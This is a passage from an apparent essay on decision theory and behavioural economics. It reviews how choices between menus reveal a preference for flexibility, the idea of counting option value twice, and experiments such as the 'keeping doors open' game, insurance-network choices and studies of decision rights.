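| {y} | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| {x, y} | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The scores are identical, although the agent always takes x and the imaginary person takes y whenever she has the second taste.

We can do the same for any ranking of this kind. For each menu M, we invent a state in which the person wants only things that are not on M. In that state, a menu scores zero if everything on it is also on M, and otherwise it scores the state's full value. If we make the states for bad menus worth much more than those for good menus, bad menus lose the most, and the totals reproduce the ranking. The invented tastes may be absurd, but we can't rule them out from the ranking of menus alone.

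Even when a person really is unsure of her tastes, we can't tell from her ranking of menus how likely she thinks each taste is. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, notes that the standard models can't separate tastes from beliefs. The imaginary person might think her two tastes equally likely, with the two options having utilities of 8 and 2 under the first taste and 0 and 2 under the second. Or she might give the first taste a probability of ¼, with utilities of 16 and 4, and the second a probability of ¾, with utilities of 0 and 4/3. Each of the three menus would get the same score in both cases.

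An agent that counts option value twice can be just as hard to identify. In the running example, after the agent has waited, B alone is worth 5, C alone is worth 4, and the two together are worth 7, but with λ = 1 the agent scores the pair at 9. An ordinary agent would give the same three scores if C were worth 0 in the first state and 8 in the second, instead of 4 in both. The double count therefore looks like a belief that the payoffs vary more than they do.

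Adding another alternative can expose a double count. As the previous section explained, this agent would pay to have act D removed, which violates Kreps's first axiom. But someone who fears temptation may also prefer a smaller menu, so this preference doesn't prove a double count.

### Comparing menus with what people later choose

Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, combine both kinds of evidence. In their model, a person first picks a menu and later picks something from it, and an observer knows how often she takes each item. They assume that her ranking of menus fits a sum over states, as in Kreps's theorem, and that her later choices fit a model in which a state occurs at random and she takes the best item for that state. The states behind her ranking need not be the ones that later occur. Two axioms link them:

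- If adding an alternative makes a menu better, she sometimes chooses that alternative from the enlarged menu.
- If she sometimes chooses an added alternative, and does so for a better reason than breaking a tie, then adding it makes the menu better.

Ties matter because a menu might contain two copies of the same thing. The agent may choose the second copy half the time and still lose nothing if it is removed. To exclude such cases, Ahn and Sarver apply the second axiom only if she would still sometimes choose the alternative after any small enough change to it and to the rest of the menu. Such changes are possible because their menus contain lotteries, whose probabilities an observer can adjust.

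Their main theorem is that both axioms hold exactly when a single set of states, probabilities and utilities explains both her choice of menu and her later choice from it. In that case, she correctly predicts her own future choices. Observing both choices also settles the question that menus alone leave open. If the imaginary person takes y from {x, y} three times in four, the second taste has a probability of ¾, and her ranking of menus then shows how much is at stake in each state.

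The first axiom separates usefulness from a love of choice. Ahn and Sarver write that it means "availability per se is not desirable". The agent that gets 1 for each alternative violates the axiom because it prefers {x, y} to {x} but never chooses y.

An agent that counts option value twice obeys this axiom, because an alternative it never chooses can't raise its option value. So an agent that passes the test doesn't have this kind of preference for choice, but may still be counting twice.

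We can use lotteries to identify an agent that simply counts alternatives. Suppose its menu has x and a lottery that gives x with probability 0.999 and y otherwise. As that probability approaches 1, the lottery becomes identical to x, and in the standard model it adds less and less value to the menu. The counting agent still adds 1 for it. An agent that cares about variety would pass this test, since a nearly identical item adds little variety.

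### What paying for an unused alternative shows

A person who pays to have salad on the menu and always eats steak has broken the first axiom, but she may not value choice for its own sake. Ahn and Sarver first interpret such a case as a mistake, in which she wrongly expected to want salad. If she obeys only the second axiom, she allows for tastes that never arise. They say this pattern suggests a pure preference for freedom of choice, and leave further analysis to future work. Their theory treats the opposite mistake more fully, where a person obeys only the first axiom and behaves as though she has overlooked some of her future tastes.

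Experience can help separate a bad forecast from a preference for choice. Suppose someone pays extra for a menu that offers salad as well as steak, then orders steak a hundred times. She now has a reason to stop paying extra if she did so because she expected to want salad, but not if she likes being able to refuse it. Ahn and Sarver mention this kind of learning as a difficulty for their method, because a person's ranking of menus may change while the observer is still collecting evidence.

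Rare needs are another difficulty. A diner who wants salad on 1% of evenings has about a 37% chance of never ordering it in 100 dinners. An observer would need to see about 300 dinners without salad before a 1% need became an unlikely explanation. No one could realistically observe long enough to do the same for fire escapes and hospitals.

An experimenter can usually tell a double count from a real preference for choice more easily by removing the agent's uncertainty. If the experimenter tells the agent which state it is in, or ensures that it will learn nothing before choosing, its option value falls to zero. Counting zero twice still gives zero, so a double count stops affecting the agent, while a preference for having alternatives remains. The table shows what different agents do when they know what they will choose and when they don't.

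| Agent | Pays for an alternative it knows it won't choose | Overpays for an alternative it may choose |
|---|---|---|
| Is unsure of its future tastes | No | No |
| Counts option value twice | No | Yes, in proportion to the option value added |
| Values having alternatives | Yes | Yes, even if the option value added is small |
| Dislikes losing alternatives | Only if it already has it | Only if it already has it |

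Delay complicates the test. If the bonus is large enough to stop the agent from acting, it never chooses anything, so there are no later choices to compare with its menus. A deadline solves this by making the agent choose before the option expires.

### Measuring the weight on option value

To detect a double count, an observer needs to know what the alternatives are worth to the person in each state. Gorji, Donkers and Dellaert (2024), in *A behavioral option value model of consumer product set choice*, measured this in four experiments on health insurance. Participants imagined that they would need physical therapy but didn't yet know how many sessions. Clinics differed in quality and distance from home, and people who expected more sessions cared more about both.

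The participants made three kinds of choice. They chose between single clinics knowing how many sessions they needed, which showed what each clinic was worth to them in each state. They then chose between single clinics without knowing, which showed how they treated the probabilities. Finally, they chose between insurance networks of three clinics each, from which they would pick one clinic later. The researchers assumed that people value a network at

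value of the best clinic to commit to now + γ × option value

This is the formula F + (1 + λ)O from the double-counting argument, with γ = 1 + λ. Here γ is a weight, not a discount factor. The correct weight is 1, and counting option value exactly twice gives a weight of 2.

| Experiment | Participants | Sessions needed | Estimated weight γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 398 | 5 or 25, equally likely | 3.9 |
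| 2 | 399 | 1 or 99, equally likely | 6.0 |
| 3, with an intake fee | 402 | 5 or 25, equally likely | 8.1 |
| 4 | 798 | 5 or 25, one of them with a 10% chance | 3.9 |

All four estimates are well above 1 but imprecise. The standard error in the second experiment implies a range of roughly 2.4 to 9.6. The researchers illustrate the size of the effect with a network that has one good clinic 35 minutes away and adds a worse one 5 minutes away. The addition would justify raising the first clinic's intake fee by about $0.50 under the correct weight, but people would accept an increase of $13 under the weight from the third experiment.

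Of all the experiments, this one comes closest to measuring a double count. Every network had three clinics, so a preference for more alternatives can't explain the result, but a preference for varied alternatives might, since networks with a high option value tend to have clinics that are good in different ways.

Error seems the better explanation, but the participants may not have calculated option value and then added it again. In the fourth experiment, they treated a 10% chance almost like an even one, giving it a weight of 0.48. They may have used a much cruder method that would also produce a high γ, such as crediting a network with its best quality and its shortest distance even when those belonged to different clinics. The choices were hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by overvaluing a network. A useful next step would be to show them what each network was worth with the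 later choice already included, and see whether they still wanted to pay more than that. People usually correct an arithmetic mistake once they see it, so still wanting to pay more would suggest a real preference for choice.

### Paying to keep doors open

The best-known experiments on keeping options are in *Keeping Doors Open* (Shin and Ariely, 2004), where participants played for real money in a computer game with three doors. Clicking on a door took the player into a room, and each click inside paid a random amount, a few cents. Players had a fixed number of clicks, so using one to switch rooms cost them the money they could have earned with it.

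For some players, the doors stayed open. For others, a door shrank every time they clicked elsewhere and vanished for good after 15 such clicks, but a single click on it restored it to full size. In the first experiment, 157 people had 100 clicks each, and all three rooms paid 3 cents a click on average. When the doors stayed open, players switched rooms 7.5 times on average and earned 8% less than they would have by staying in one room. When the doors could vanish, they switched 16.7 times and earned 14% less.

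Players didn't know that the rooms were equally good, so some of this switching was a sensible way to find out. Shin and Ariely therefore ran three more experiments to test other explanations.

**Learning about the rooms.** In the second experiment, 105 people had 50 clicks each. Some played a full practice game first, and others were told beforehand that all the rooms had the same average. Both groups switched somewhat less than players who got neither, but the effect of vanishing doors didn't change detectably. Across all the groups, players gave up their first room after about 27 clicks if doors could vanish and after about 10 if they couldn't. Players whose doors could vanish were also more likely to visit a room for a single click and go straight back, which used three clicks and gave them very little information.

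For players who care only about average earnings and know that every room has the same average, an extra door has no option value. A double count can't explain why they keep it open. (A few may have been looking for a room with steadier or more exciting payoffs, since they didn't know which room was which.)

**Failing to notice the cost.** In the third experiment, 86 people played a practice game and then the real one, and some paid a fee of 3 cents per switch. The threat of vanishing doors still raised switching, from 5.4 to 13.3. Shin and Ariely say that the fee doubled the cost of a switch, but their own list of payoffs puts a click at 10 cents in this experiment, so the fee seems to have raised the cost by only 30%. Average switching was 10.8 without the fee and 6.7 with it. That difference is large, but with so few players it could be due to chance, so the experiment is weak evidence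 that people ignore the price of keeping options.

**Wanting flexibility.** The fourth experiment had 91 players and rooms that paid 2.5, 3 and 3.5 cents on average. Some players could click a box to bring back a vanished door, at a price of 0, 6 or 30 cents. When the price was zero, letting a door vanish cost them nothing, and they had the same choices as players whose doors never vanished.

| Condition | Average number of switches |
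|---|---|
| Doors stay open | 6.1 |
| Doors vanish for good | 12.8 |
| Doors vanish, free to bring back | 10.4 |
| Doors vanish, 6 cents to bring back | 13.0 |
| Doors vanish, 30 cents to bring back | 12.1 |

An agent that valued flexibility, whether once, twice or for its own sake, would treat the first and third conditions alike, but the players switched 10.4 times in one and 6.1 times in the other. Shin and Ariely conclude that people mainly dislike seeing an option disappear. This is probably the best explanation for their results, although the conditions averaged fewer than 20 players each. About two thirds of the extra switching remained when bringing a door back was free. The rest could reflect a desire for flexibility or chance, since the groups with vanishing doors didn't differ significantly from one another.

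They also found that players were four times as likely to give up first on a room they knew less about, which they attribute to attachment to the familiar rooms. A simpler explanation is that players who got poor payoffs from their first few clicks in a room had little reason to go back, so they would both know less about it and abandon it sooner.

### When people let doors close

Two later studies reproduced the door effect and found that its size depends on what people think the doors are worth. In *When to Walk Away*, Ejova, Navarro and Perfors (2009) divided 32 players among four conditions of a game with nine doors and 300 clicks. When all the rooms paid the same on average and unused doors vanished, players still switched about four times in the last ten clicks, when an open door was almost useless. They tended to keep four to six doors open. When some rooms paid an average of 5 points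 a click and others only 3 or 1, players kept one to three open.

People are therefore willing to lose a door once they can see that it is bad. They may dislike losing an option more when it is worth more, or they may have been unsure which rooms were better, since players had more trouble telling the rooms apart when their averages were equal. The study can't separate these explanations, because it had eight people in each condition and large differences between individuals.

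Neth, Engelmann and Mayrhofer (2014), in *Foraging for Alternatives*, changed what people expected but not the payoffs. They had 63 students visit three imaginary casinos, each with three rooms and a slot machine in each room. Every machine's payoffs stayed the same throughout, but according to rumour, the machines in one casino paid more as a player kept using them, those in another paid less, and only those in the third stayed the same.

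In the casino with supposedly steady machines, players switched 5.5 times when the rooms stayed open and 8.9 times when unused rooms closed. The threat of closure had its largest effect where players expected machines to wear out, which is where a spare room would be most useful. Neth and colleagues suggest that the habit of keeping options open may be a sensible adaptation to a world where many resources run out.

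Their results partly support this. Players adjusted their play to their beliefs, so an observer who ignored those beliefs would mistake some reasonable caution for error. But the threat of closure also increased switching in the casino where machines supposedly improved with use, which gave players good reason to stay put. The extra switches didn't help players find better machines, since their average payoff per play was no higher when rooms could close. In the steady casino, the extra switching used up about 3% of their clicks.

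### Paying to decide for oneself

Experiments on who gets to decide give more evidence that people value choice in itself than the door games, which give little. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014), one participant, the principal, either chose a task and a level of effort herself or delegated both choices to another participant, the agent, whose interests differed from hers. If she delegated, she could set a minimum effort.

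The experimenters first find the minimum terms on which a participant will hand over control, at which point keeping control and delegating are equally good to her. Each option leads to known payoffs with known probabilities, so they can present both to her again as plain gambles in which nobody makes a decision. If she cared only about payoffs, she would value the two gambles equally. If she instead values the gamble from delegating at 110 and the one from keeping control at 100, she was giving up 10 to keep control.

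Bartling and colleagues found that a large majority of their participants valued the right to decide beyond its practical benefit. Their design is good for telling a preference for choice from a double count. The principal learns nothing useful by keeping control, so she has no option value to count twice, and comparing the gambles controls for the payoffs. Part of the result may be due to her reluctance to give up something she already has.

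*The Control Premium*, by Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), reaches a similar conclusion with a quiz. Participants chose whether to bet on their own answer to a question or on a partner's. Overconfidence could lead them to bet on themselves too often, so the researchers separately asked how likely they thought each answer was to be right. Given those beliefs, participants would have bet on themselves in 56.4% of cases if they had wanted only money. They actually did so in 64.9%, and the average participant gave up between 8% and 15% of expected earnings to stay in control. Because the calculation uses the participants' own beliefs, overconfidence can't explain the gap unless they misreported those beliefs.

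*On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* repeats in France and Japan the experiment by Bartling and colleagues. It finds that neither liking power over others nor disliking others' power over oneself explains the value people place on deciding. They may simply like to make their own decisions.

If so, their preference is for making a choice rather than leaving one open. A principal who keeps control uses it immediately, and a participant who bets on herself answers the question. Their behaviour supports a term like Sen's, in which the value comes from having chosen freely, but not a bonus that grows for as long as the agent puts off choosing.

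### Gift certificates that nobody used

People also fail to use options they intend to use. In *Procrastination of Enjoyable Experiences*, Shu and Gneezy (2010) gave people certificates for a pastry shop that were valid for either three weeks or two months. People with the longer deadline were more confident that they would use the certificate, but only 6% of them did, compared with 31% of those with the shorter deadline.

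Plain delay explains this result better than hoarding does. With two months to use the certificate, people always had another day on which to have the cake. Most of them let it expire, whereas an agent that earns a bonus for holding an option would still use it on the last day, and so would someone who simply enjoyed having the certificate. These people had also expected to use it, so they weren't knowingly keeping it for its own sake.
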